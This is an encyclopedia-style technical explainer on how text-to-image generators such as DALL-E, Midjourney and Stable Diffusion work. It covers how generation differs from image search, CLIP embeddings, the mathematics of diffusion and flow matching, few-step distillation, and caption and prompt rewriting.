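# Text-to-image generators: how DALL-E, Midjourney and similar systems make pictures from words instead of finding photographs

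## How generating an image differs from searching for one

A text-to-image generator computes a new picture to match a written description, called the prompt. Well-known generators include DALL-E and its successor GPT Image, both from the American company OpenAI; Midjourney, from a company of the same name; and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run. An image search engine such as Google Images, which opened in July 2001, instead finds existing pictures on the web and shows them with links to the pages where they appear.

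Generating an image and searching for one can look the same to the user, who types words and gets pictures. Google now offers both in one place. *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* (Kellett, 2026) announced that Google Search would start generating pictures inside its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, for people who have in mind an image that does not exist yet. But the two systems have little in common, and the request "a red bicycle on a frozen lake" shows how they differ.

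### What a search engine does with the request

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. According to Google's *How Search works*, automated programs first crawl the web and download text, images and videos. Google then analyses those files and stores what it finds in an index, a very large database. Only the last stage, serving results, involves the user.

A search engine gets much of its information about what a photograph shows from the words nearby. Google tells website owners that it relies on the alt text (a short description that a page's author attaches to an image, partly for people who cannot see it), the captions and other contents of the page, and computer vision. The file name has a small effect. A photograph of the bicycle on somebody's cycling blog, with the alt text "red bike on the ice", is therefore easier to find than the same photograph with no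 text around it.

A newer search method does not need the words surrounding an image. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar contents get similar lists. To demonstrate Microsoft's *Turing Bletchley*, a 2021 model, engineers used one network to convert 30 million random web images to embeddings, without using captions, and stored the results. A second network converted each text query to an embedding, and the system returned the images whose embeddings were closest to the query's. A Finnish query meaning "cat programming" returned images of cats at computers. Microsoft has since added a third version of the model to Bing's image search, as Neowin's *Microsoft announces Turing Bletchley v3 vision-language model for Bing image searches* reported.

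Comparing a query with every picture on the web would take too long, so search engines first discard unlikely matches. *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft did this for users who search with a picture instead of words. The index held tens of billions of images. A crude comparison cut these to several million within a few milliseconds, and a comparison using one compressed embedding per image cut those to thousands. The system then ranked only the remaining images on its full set of features. The whole process took less than 200 milliseconds. Compression reduced each image's embedding from 8 kilobytes to about 25 bytes.

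An image search returns a list of existing files. *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026), an explainer on Google's own blog, compares the search backend to a library of billions of web results. The comparison is apt because if a picture of a red bicycle turns up, somebody photographed or drew it, and the engine can give its web address.

### What a generator does with it

A digital picture is a grid of small coloured squares called pixels, each defined by three numbers for its red, green and blue. A picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high is therefore a list of 786,432 numbers. Generating a picture means choosing all of these numbers. Almost every possible choice looks like the static on an untuned television, and only a tiny fraction looks like a bicycle on ice.

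A neural network makes the choice. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. The multipliers in that arithmetic are called weights, and they start out random. In training, a program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. They are all the network keeps from the training images, and it has no access to the image files when it runs.

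Stable Diffusion and similar systems, called diffusion models, are trained to remove noise from pictures. During training, the program adds random noise to a captioned photograph, and the network estimates that noise. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a picture remains. Another family of generators builds the picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) write the generation process as Gen(p; r), where p is the prompt and r is the random noise.

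To make the bicycle picture, the software first converts the prompt into embeddings. It then generates a field of noise from a seed, a number that determines exactly what the noise will be. The network takes the noise and the embeddings and removes some of the noise, then repeats this step on the result. The last set of numbers becomes an image file. The system never opens a photograph of a bicycle or a lake, although some recent generators search the web first and use the photographs they find as a guide.

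The generator uses randomness because a prompt never fully specifies the picture. The bicycle might lean on a fishing hut or lie on its side, at dusk or at noon. A probability distribution assigns a likelihood to each possible outcome, such as one in six for each face of a fair die. Training gives the network an approximate distribution over pictures, in which pictures that suit the prompt and resemble the training images are likely and static is almost impossible. Each run draws one picture from this distribution.

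### One set of numbers for words and pictures

Image generators and image search systems both need a way to relate words to images, and the best-known one is OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings share one space, so the embedding of a photograph of a red bicycle should be close to the embedding of the words "a red bicycle".

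The researchers gathered 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet. They did so by searching: they drew up 500,000 queries, starting from the words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Training then proceeded in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of that size allows more than a billion ways to pair an image with a text, and only 32,768 of them are right. For every combination the program computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a number that is highest when both point in the same direction, and multiplies it by a scaling factor that is itself learned. Call the result s(i, j) for image i and text j. The penalty for image i is

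−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption among all the captions in the batch. If it is near 1, the penalty is near zero, while guessing at random among 32,768 captions gives a penalty of about 10.4. The program computes the same penalty for each text against all the images, averages the two, and adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs move closer together and the rest move apart.

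Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact wording of each image's caption, which was a poor target because captions vary so much. The model learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order. Training that baseline to match images with captions instead made it another four times more efficient.

A search engine compares the embedding of a query with the embeddings of stored images and returns the files that match most closely, as Microsoft did with its 30 million images. A generator uses the embedding as input for making a new picture. The first version of Stable Diffusion takes its prompt as embeddings from CLIP's text encoder, as Wolfram's *Stable Diffusion V1* documents. DALL-E 2 adds a step, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Foundation Models in Medicine* (2024). It first produces a CLIP image embedding from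 the text, in effect the coordinates of a suitable picture, and a diffusion model then makes a picture to match.

### Where the user notices the difference

If nobody has ever photographed a red bicycle on a frozen lake, an embedding search for one still returns the nearest image, perhaps a red bicycle in a snowy street or a blue one on ice. It cannot put the red bicycle on the ice, but a generator can. Even a very early generator, described in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues, 2015), could make new combinations. When asked for red, green and blue school buses, it produced blurry but recognisable buses in those colours, although every school bus identified as such in its training set was yellow. However, a generated image is evidence only of what such photographs tend to look like, whereas a photograph found by search is some evidence that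 a bicycle once stood on a lake.

A search engine gives much the same results if a search is repeated a minute later, since its index has barely changed. An image generator given the same prompt again normally starts from new noise, so it returns a different bicycle, shore and light. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat nearly identical pictures from one prompt and many different seeds, the numbers that determine the noise, as a sign that the model has memorised a training image. Users who can set the seed, such as those running Stable Diffusion on their own machines, can get the same picture again by reusing the seed with the same prompt, model and settings.

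A search result links to where the picture came from, and since 2011 Google has also let people upload a picture to trace its original source. A newly generated image has no earlier copy to trace. The generator also cannot list the photographs behind it, because training on each example adjusts the model's weights without recording which example caused which change. A reverse image search can still find pictures that resemble the new one, but resemblance alone does not mean they were its sources.

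### Is there a library hidden inside?

Stable Diffusion is too small to store copies of all its training pictures and paste from them. Its makers published the weights, so its size can be checked. Nasr and colleagues describe the first version as having 890 million weights and a training set of 160 million images. At 4 bytes per weight, the usual format in training, the model takes up 3.56 gigabytes, or about 22 bytes per training image.

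An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 bytes, about 35,000 times as much as 22 bytes. A JPEG of the same dimensions might still take 40 kilobytes, while 22 bytes of plain text would hold only "a red bicycle on a fro". Bing's embeddings are about as small, at 25 bytes each, which is enough to judge whether two pictures are alike but far too little to redraw one.

If anything, this calculation overstates the number of bytes of weights per training image. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives sample code that loads the weights at 2 bytes each, which halves the average to 11 bytes per image. It also records that training began on another collection, laion2B-en, whose name suggests about two billion images, before moving to a high-resolution set of 170 million. Counting the first collection would lower the average further.

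So the model cannot store all its training pictures. But 22 bytes per picture is only an average, and training need not divide the space evenly. If the network used its weights for nothing else, the same 3.56 gigabytes could hold about 4,500 of those pictures uncompressed, or nearly 90,000 as JPEGs. A small minority could therefore survive more or less whole, and Nasr and colleagues did extract near-copies of some.

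### From collages to GPT Image

Early attempts to turn sentences into pictures worked by searching. *A Text-to-Picture Synthesis System for Augmenting Communication* (Zhu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that illustrated children's stories and news articles. It picked out phrases that were both important and easy to picture. To judge how easy a word was to picture, it compared Google's count of images for the word with its count of web pages. "Banana" scored 0.84 out of 1 and "Bayesian" 0.09. For each phrase, the program took an image from a clip-art library or, failing that, from the first 15 Google Images results. It then tried a thousand layouts and kept the best, with little overlap and the most important image near the centre. The result was a new collage made entirely of existing pictures.

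alignDRAW, a 2015 model by Mansimov and colleagues, computed the pixels of a new image instead of retrieving a photograph. The researchers trained it at the University of Toronto on 82,783 captioned photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It drew each image patch by patch, giving more weight to some words of the caption than to others. It could make a rough image for "A stop sign is flying in blue skies", but its cats and dogs looked much the same. To check for copying, the researchers compared some of the results with the training images closest to them pixel by pixel, and found that the model had not simply reproduced them.

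Image quality improved with scale. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) reports that OpenAI trained the first DALL-E, a network with 12 billion weights, on 250 million pairs of images and texts. OpenAI described the method but did not release the model, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) traces a series of closed image models, including DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, to that decision. DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022 and Midjourney in July. That August, by contrast, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with its weights. In March 2025 OpenAI built the first GPT Image model into ChatGPT, so people could ask for pictures during a conversation. Google released Nano Banana that August and Nano Banana Pro in November. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) credited the Pro version with diagrams that made sense and clean lettering inside pictures, which had been a weakness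 of generators for years.

The lead has kept changing since. In April 2026, OpenAI's Images 2.0 took first place on Image Arena, which ranks models by people's choices between pairs of pictures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* called its margin the largest the ranking had recorded. By August, Microsoft held second place, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). In September, Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, quoted a company figure of more than 3 billion images made with OpenAI's tools each week. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, puts the figure at 4 billion.

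Midjourney made V8.2 its default model on 24 July 2026 (Crosley, 2026, *Midjourney V8 Prompting*) and has since begun testing a version that edits images on instruction and accepts up to four reference pictures, according to Powerdrill. VidMuse's *Midjourney 8.2* lists no disclosed architecture, open weights or public interface for other software. OpenAI sells such an interface but also keeps the weights of its GPT Image models private. Outsiders therefore cannot count the weights in either company's current model and work out how many bytes it has for each training image, as they can with Stable Diffusion.

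## How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

A diffusion model estimates and removes noise with arithmetic short enough to follow step by step. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a simple way to train them and reported the first high-quality results. Text-to-image generators use the same arithmetic, but the network also receives the prompt's embeddings, and most generators work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels.

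### Training on noisy pictures

To make a training example, the program takes a clean picture, x₀, and rescales its pixel values from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to +1. For every value it also draws a random number ε from a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1. It then mixes the two:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1−a) · ε

The number a sets how much of the picture remains, from the intact picture at a = 1 to pure noise at a = 0, and t labels the noise level. The square roots keep the spread of the values roughly the same at every level. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels. With their settings, a drops to one half at about level 260 and to 0.00004 at level 1,000, where the picture's weight in the mixture is only 0.6 per cent.

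The program picks a picture, a noise level and a fresh ε at random and computes x_t. The network receives x_t and the level and returns its estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the weights. The penalty is the squared error, added up over all the values in the picture:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

After each adjustment of the weights, the program moves on to another picture. It trains the same network on all 1,000 noise levels. The program can use the mixing formula to add any level of noise in a single calculation, so it never has to add the noise gradually.

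The theory behind the method prescribes a more complicated penalty, which weights the noise levels differently. Ho and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. The theoretical penalty gave 13.51 and the simple one 3.17. The simple penalty puts less weight on pictures with very little noise, so training concentrates on the harder cases. Neglecting the finest detail does little harm because, by the researchers' calculation, more than half of the data needed for an exact copy of one of these pictures describes differences too small to see.

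Because the network is trained to minimize squared error, it learns to estimate the average of all the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. If a noisy picture could equally well have started as a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the best estimate of the clean picture is a blur of both cats, which is why a diffusion model needs more than one step.

### Removing the noise in steps

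An estimate of the noise gives an estimate of the clean picture as well, since the mixing formula also works backwards. With ε̂ for the estimated noise, the estimated clean picture is

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1−a) · ε̂) / √a

Generation begins with a field of pure noise. The program runs the network, computes x̂₀, and then mixes that estimate with a smaller dose of the estimated noise. The result is a picture at a lower noise level, with a larger number a′ in place of a:

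x_new = √a′ · x̂₀ + √(1−a′) · ε̂

The program feeds x_new back into the network and repeats the calculation until a′ reaches 1 and no noise remains. The first estimate x̂₀ is little more than a blur because it averages over a huge range of pictures. The program moves only part of the way towards it, which gives a slightly clearer picture. Fewer clean pictures could have produced this one, so the next estimate is sharper.

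*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced this version of the loop, in which the only randomness is in the starting noise. The original loop of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise at every step. Both loops can use the same trained network.

If the loop adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise determines the picture. Song and colleagues ran such a loop from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps, and in many cases 20 steps gave much the same picture as 1,000, differing only in small details. A user who reuses a seed with this kind of loop can therefore try out a composition in a few steps, then rerun it with more.

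### Layout comes before detail

In the estimates x̂₀ from successive steps, large shapes appear first and fine detail last. Ho and colleagues showed this with small photographs and then tested it on faces. They stopped the process partway and finished the same half-made face several times with different random noise. The finished faces shared only their large-scale features when the process was stopped early, with a lot of noise left, and differed only in fine detail when it was stopped late.

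Noise hides small things better than large ones. Suppose a patch of n pixels all have the same colour. Averaging over the patch cancels much of the noise, and the error that remains in the estimated colour is

√((1−a)/a) / √n

At a = 0.01, the error for a single pixel is about 10, which is far too large to be useful on a scale from −1 to +1. For the average of a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, it is about 0.1. At this stage the network can therefore detect that the top of the picture is pale and the bottom dark, but it has no information about details as small as a bicycle spoke.

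Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) used the same reasoning to set noise levels for large pictures in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3. Doubling a picture's width and height halves the error, so the same amount of noise destroys less of a large picture than of a small one. They therefore shifted their schedule towards heavier noise for pictures 1,024 pixels wide and high, and people who compared the results strongly preferred the shifted version.

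According to *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025), an ordinary diffusion model settles the composition of a picture in about the first 30 per cent of its steps and mostly refines it in the rest.

### A dataset of two numbers

A picture with a single pixel is simple enough to work through the whole procedure by hand. Suppose the training set contains only two such pictures, one black (−1) and one white (+1), both equally common. A formula then gives the best possible estimate, so no network is needed.

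A noisy value x could have come from either picture. Under the bell curve, the odds of white against black are e^(2√a·x/(1−a)) to 1. The best estimate of the clean value is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by their probabilities, and this simplifies to

x̂₀ = tanh(√a · x / (1−a))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Suppose that the loop has reached a = 0.5 and the noisy value is 0.3. The formula gives tanh(0.42) = 0.40. White is more likely than black, by about 70 per cent to 30, and the estimate is a compromise that matches neither training picture. The implied noise is (0.3 − 0.707 × 0.40) / 0.707, or about 0.02.

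The next step goes to a′ = 0.8. The new value is √0.8 × 0.40 + √0.2 × 0.02 = 0.37. It has barely moved, but there is now much less noise that could explain it away, and the estimate of the clean value jumps to 0.93. Two more steps complete the slide to white:

| Noise setting a | Value x | Estimated clean value | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.93 | −1.03 |
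| 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – |

A start at −0.3 gives the same numbers with the signs reversed and ends at −1. The loop turns every positive value white and every negative value black. The starting noise is positive half the time, so the loop produces the two pictures in the same proportions as the training set. If the loop added fresh noise at every step, a value starting at 0.3 would drift below zero and end at −1 in about 30 per cent of runs, but the overall proportions would stay the same.

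Going straight from a = 0.5 to a = 1 would return 0.40, a light grey that occurs nowhere in the training set. A photograph generated in too few steps likewise comes out blurry, as a mixture of several possible pictures.

The formula is a perfect denoiser for this training set, and it can only return one of the two training pictures. Networks trained on millions of photographs usually produce pictures that are not in their training sets, for reasons explained later.

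### The direction in which pictures become more probable

Another description of the same process uses the probability of each noisy picture. If every possible picture were a point in a landscape, with height equal to the logarithm of its probability, the score at any point would be the direction and steepness of the steepest climb. The score has one number per pixel value, and together these numbers show which small changes would raise the probability fastest. It is written ∇ log p_t(x), where x is the picture and p_t is the distribution of pictures at noise level t.

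Nobody can write down p_t for photographs, but a network that predicts noise supplies the score anyway:

score = −ε̂ / √(1−a)

Noise moves a picture away from probable pictures, so the way back is in the opposite direction to the noise. The formula holds exactly when ε̂ is the average of all the noise that could have produced x, which is the prediction that minimizes squared error. By training on pairs of pictures and noise, the network therefore learns the slope of the probability landscape without ever computing its height.

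In the one-pixel example at a = 0.5, the two possible pictures overlap so heavily that the landscape is a single hill with a nearly flat top, and the score at 0.3 is −0.03. At a = 0.8, the hill has split into two peaks near −0.9 and +0.9, and the score at 0.37 is +2.3, a steep slope towards the white peak. The landscape for real pictures has an enormous number of peaks. They blur together at high noise and separate as the noise falls, so the loop can settle on a region first and a particular picture later. If the loop used only the final landscape, it would start from random static far from any peak, with no reliable slope to follow.

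Ho and colleagues pointed out that their loop resembles Langevin dynamics, a method from physics that moves a point uphill while shaking it at random. In their loop, the noise estimate acts as a learned slope. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) generalized the link. It describes the gradual addition of noise as a continuous process and gives the equation for running that process in reverse. The score is the only unknown in that equation, so once a network has learned it, a program can generate pictures with standard numerical methods. Sampling also became the familiar problem of following a curve in as few steps as possible.

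### Flow matching

Flow matching uses a simpler mixture, in which picture and noise combine in plain proportions:

x_t = (1−t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. As t grows, every pixel moves in a straight line at constant speed from its clean value to its noise value, so its velocity is ε − x₀. The network learns to estimate this velocity from x_t and t, again by minimizing squared error. To generate a picture, the program starts from noise at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts the estimated velocity multiplied by the step size.

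Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, called this straight-line version rectified flow. It is attractive for its speed, because a program can follow a straight path in one step without error, while a curved path needs many short steps. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), Lipman and colleagues developed flow matching in a more general form, which includes the mixtures used in diffusion models as a special case, and found the straight paths simpler and faster.

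The paths that a trained model follows are not quite straight, however. Many of the training lines pass through the same point in different directions, and the network can only learn the average direction. In the one-pixel dataset, lines from a starting noise of 0.6 go up to white and down to black. The noise at t = 1 gives no information about which picture is meant, so the best velocity points at their average, 0. A single step therefore produces a mid-grey pixel. If the program re-estimates the velocity at t = 0.5 and t = 0.25, the value goes from 0.6 to 0.30, then up to 0.42 and finally to 1.00. It first moves towards the average, then turns towards white once the partly denoised value makes white more likely.

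Liu and colleagues proposed straightening the paths with a second round of training, called reflow. The trained model generates pictures from many fields of noise, and a new model trains on these pairs of noise and picture. In the one-pixel case, the noise 0.6 now always goes with white, so the lines no longer cross. The new velocity at 0.6 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and one step gives exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, their method reached an FID of 4.85 with a single step, a record for one-step diffusion and flow models at the time. They advised against many rounds of reflow because each round trains on the imperfect output of the one before.

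With bell-curve noise, flow matching and diffusion turn out to be the same kind of model. Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching*, showed that they differ only in the schedule of noise levels and in how much each level counts during training. Dividing the straight-line mixture by √((1−t)² + t²) turns it into the diffusion formula, with

a = (1−t)² / ((1−t)² + t²)

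so t = 0.5 corresponds to a = 0.5. Developers can therefore adopt flow matching without giving up the methods that others had worked out for diffusion models.

The main evidence for the switch comes from Esser and colleagues, who trained 61 formulations of diffusion and flow matching on each of two image collections. They ranked the results under 24 combinations of collection, sampling settings and saved weights. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, worse than the earlier Stable Diffusion recipe's 2.88. Rectified flow won, with an average rank of 1.54, only after the researchers changed the training to draw intermediate noise levels more often. Those levels are the hardest because the network has to work out what the picture shows, whereas at t = 1 its best guess is the average picture and at t = 0 the average noise.

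The advantage was largest with few steps. At five steps, the improved rectified flow had an average rank of 1.25 and the older recipe 4.25, where lower is better. At 50 steps, the ranks were 1.50 and 2.75. Cutting the steps also hurt larger models less. Going from 50 steps to five lowered a measure of how well pictures match their prompts by 4.3 per cent in the smallest model tested this way and by 2.7 per cent in the largest.

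Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models from the German company Black Forest Labs are both rectified-flow models, according to *ConceptAttention* (2025), which calls them diffusion models for convenience. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, the MIT course notes by Holderrieth and Erives (2026), also counts Google's Nano Banana as a flow-matching model. A straight path from noise to image is easy to describe and program, and it holds up better when there are few steps. But much of the measured gain in quality came from choosing which noise levels to train on.

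### Fewer steps, and what they cost

Every step needs at least one run of the network, so the number of steps largely decides how long a picture takes. The original 1,000-step loop needed about 20 hours to make 50,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, as Song and colleagues measured. They compared their own loop with one that adds fresh noise, using one trained network for both. These are the FID scores on CIFAR-10, where lower is better:

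| Steps | No fresh noise | Fresh noise at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 41.07 |
| 20 | 6.84 | 18.36 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 8.01 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 5.78 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 4.73 |

Adding more fresh noise, as Ho and colleagues had done for these pictures, gave the best score of all at 1,000 steps, 3.17 (lower is better), but a very poor 367 at ten. Fresh noise helps correct earlier errors if many steps remain, but with few steps the loop can't remove the noise it has added.

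Getting down to four steps usually takes more training. In distillation, a finished model (the teacher) helps train a second model (the student) to do the same work in fewer steps. For Qwen-Image-2.0, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen (2026) distilled a 40-step model into one that runs the network four times per picture.

Distribution matching distillation trains the student to produce the same distribution of pictures as the teacher, without making it imitate the teacher's path. The student produces a picture, and the program adds noise to it. Two networks then estimate the score at that noisy picture. The teacher's score points towards pictures the teacher would be likely to make. The score from a helper network, which trains continually on the student's output, points towards pictures the student tends to make. The program subtracts the helper's score from the teacher's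 and changes the student's weights so that its picture moves in the resulting direction. Once the two distributions match, the difference is zero and the student stops changing.

Qwen describes the four-step pictures as visually comparable to the 40-step ones. Its evidence is side-by-side examples of portraits, landscapes and natural scenes, with no scores. Such examples can show that individual pictures look good, but not whether the student model still makes pictures as varied from one prompt.

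*Phased DMD* (2025) compared the variety of pictures from original and distilled models, using eight pictures for each of 21 short prompts and the same eight seeds for every model. The original models, at 40 steps, gave the most varied pictures. Plain distribution matching in four steps lost fine detail. Its successor, DMD2, also trains the student against a network that learns to tell its pictures from real ones, which recovered the quality but reduced the variety. The paper's own method kept more variety than plain distribution matching or DMD2, but the gain was marginal on the first Qwen-Image model, which the researchers attributed to that model's limited variety before distillation.

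The loss of variety is easy to miss because each picture can look fine on its own. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this loss from the failure to draw certain subjects at all. A distilled model may draw convincing pictures for every prompt but give nearly the same picture for each seed. That matters to users who ask for four versions of a bicycle on a lake so they can choose between them.

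One cause is that distribution matching trains the student to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the mismatch over the student's own pictures. If the student stops making some kind of picture, that kind drops out of the average and adds no penalty, as *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains for video models. On the one-pixel dataset, a student that always returned white would have a reverse divergence of only 0.69. If the average ran over the training pictures instead, the missing black picture would make the divergence infinite.

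Guidance may be another cause. It exaggerates the prompt's effect on each step, and it narrows the range of pictures in ordinary models too. *1.x-Distill* (2026) argues that strong guidance in the teacher is an important cause of the collapse, and turns it off at the noisiest levels during distillation. But *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found a collapse that guidance could not fully explain. It distilled the same FLUX.1-dev teacher into the same four-step student on the same million images, changing only the training objective. Distribution matching and training against a picture-judging network both narrowed the student's range even when guidance stayed fixed, and stronger guidance made the narrowing worse. This is good evidence that the objective itself causes much of the collapse.

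A distilled model loses variety mostly in its first step. That step fixes the composition, according to *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, whereas the original model spreads that choice over nearly a third of its steps. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) tested whether the first step was responsible by having the original model do that part of the work and leaving the distilled model's other three steps unchanged. This restored most of the variety.

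Some repairs leave the model unchanged and make several pictures differ more from one another while the program generates them. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) compares such methods on FLUX.2-Klein-4B, a distilled model that takes 0.14 seconds for its four steps. One method raised a standard measure of variety from 0.46 to 0.48 but more than tripled the time, to 0.45 seconds. Another reached 0.50 without taking longer, but its pictures matched their prompts far less well. Correcting only the first step takes less computation. The method in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* adds about 0.002 per cent to the number of weights in a four-step FLUX.1-dev model, and its training uses 8,000 pairs of prompts and starting noise, but no pictures.

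## How the prompt steers the picture

A caption narrows the range of clean pictures that the denoiser, the network that estimates the noise, has to average over. If it receives "a cat facing left" along with the noisy picture, it no longer has to blend cats facing left with cats facing right. Text-to-image training therefore pairs every picture with a caption, and the network learns to use the words because they reduce its error. How much it learns about a word depends on how well the captions describe the pictures.

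### Captions from the web and from machines

The easiest captions to collect are the alt texts already attached to pictures on web pages. The best-known collection of this kind is LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion web images with their alt text, and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. Developers filter such collections heavily. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Qwen removed broken files, duplicates, inappropriate content and images that were too small. It also discarded pairs in which the CLIP embeddings of the image and its caption matched poorly.

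Filtering cannot add details that a caption leaves out. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper behind DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues argued that people who write captions name the main subject and omit details such as the sink in a kitchen or the number, positions and colours of objects. Some alt text doesn't describe the image at all. One photograph of a bathroom was labelled "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

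The researchers built a captioner, a language model that writes a description of an image from its CLIP embedding, and fine-tuned it on a small set of long, detailed captions. For an image of a bathroom, it wrote several sentences mentioning the white freestanding bathtub, the wooden wall, three hanging lamps and a potted plant.

The researchers then trained three generators of identical design on the same images. One used only the original captions, written by people on the web. The other two used machine-written captions for 95 per cent of the images, short ones for one model and long ones for the other. Each model went through about a billion training examples and then made 50,000 pictures. The researchers measured how well the pictures matched their captions by CLIP score, the cosine similarity of the image and caption embeddings multiplied by 100. On the original captions, the model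 trained on long captions scored about 27.1 and the model trained only on original captions 26.8. The gap was much wider on long descriptions, but the same captioner had written those, which favoured the model trained on its prose, so the small gain on the original captions is the fairer result.

Scores improved as the share of machine-written captions rose, up to the 95 per cent that DALL-E 3 used. The other 5 per cent were written by people, so that the model also trained on human writing. If every training caption began with "a" and ended with a full stop, a generator might handle other prompts badly.

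DALL-E 3 followed prompts far better than its rivals of the time. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts, a version of GPT-4 that reads images judged 70.4 per cent of its pictures correct, against 49.0 per cent for DALL-E 2 and 46.9 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL. The training captions do not explain the whole difference, because DALL-E 3 was also larger and had other improvements that Betker and colleagues did not test separately. Its mistakes are better evidence that captions matter, because they resemble the captioner's. DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "behind" and "to the left of", and the captioner was unreliable about where objects stood. DALL-E 3 also struggled to draw named species, after training on captions that included invented species names for drawings of plants.

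Machine-written captions have since become more specialised. Qwen uses one type for general description, one for slides and posters full of text, one that adds background knowledge, and one that lists the parts of a diagram and their relations. Lee, Millon and colleagues describe in *Krea 2 Technical Report* how the image-software company Krea first runs a program that reads any lettering in the picture, then gives the captioner that text along with details such as camera settings and known names. A cheaper language model rewrites the long caption at several lengths. The team also used a ranking of Wikipedia articles to list about five million things a picture could show, searched its captions for each, and favoured images of the rare ones.

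Developers disagree about whether to train on machine-made pictures. Krea kept them out of its main training set because even a small share biased the model's output, while Qwen adds synthetic images once training reaches a resolution of 512 pixels.

### Rewriting the prompt

A generator trained on paragraph-long captions does worse with short prompts such as "a cat on a sofa", so many systems first have a language model expand the prompt. When Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the DrawBench prompts, DALL-E 3's score rose from 70.4 to 81.0 per cent, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL gained only three or four points. GPT-4 expanded one prompt, "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter", into a scene in which a customer holds a gigantic coin and a cashier hands over a tiny pizza, so the description put each size next to its object.

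Qwen used a language model to strip the lighting, the layout or the background from detailed image descriptions until they resembled what users type. It then trained its rewriter, a second model with about nine billion weights, to restore the missing detail. In the next stage, the image generator drew pictures from the rewritten prompts, other models scored the pictures, and training adjusted the rewriter to raise the scores.

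Rewriting a prompt fills in choices the user left open, and it can fill them in the same way every time. Lee and colleagues found that a rewriter trained for high scores tends to settle on one safe style. They added a reward for variety among the pictures from one prompt and had to keep it on throughout training, because the pictures quickly became more alike when they reduced it too far.

### From words to embeddings

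A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces an embedding for each. The CLIP encoder in the first Stable Diffusion was trained to pick the right caption for an image out of a large batch. That task rarely depends on grammar. A network can usually tell "a red cube on a blue ball" from thousands of unrelated captions by detecting the cube, the ball and the two colours, without working out which colour belongs to which object.

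DALL-E 3 used T5-XXL, a language model trained on text alone. Such a model has to keep track of sentence structure. But its tokens often stand for whole words, so the image network has to map those words to letters. Betker and colleagues suspected that this was why DALL-E 3 dropped or added letters in signs.

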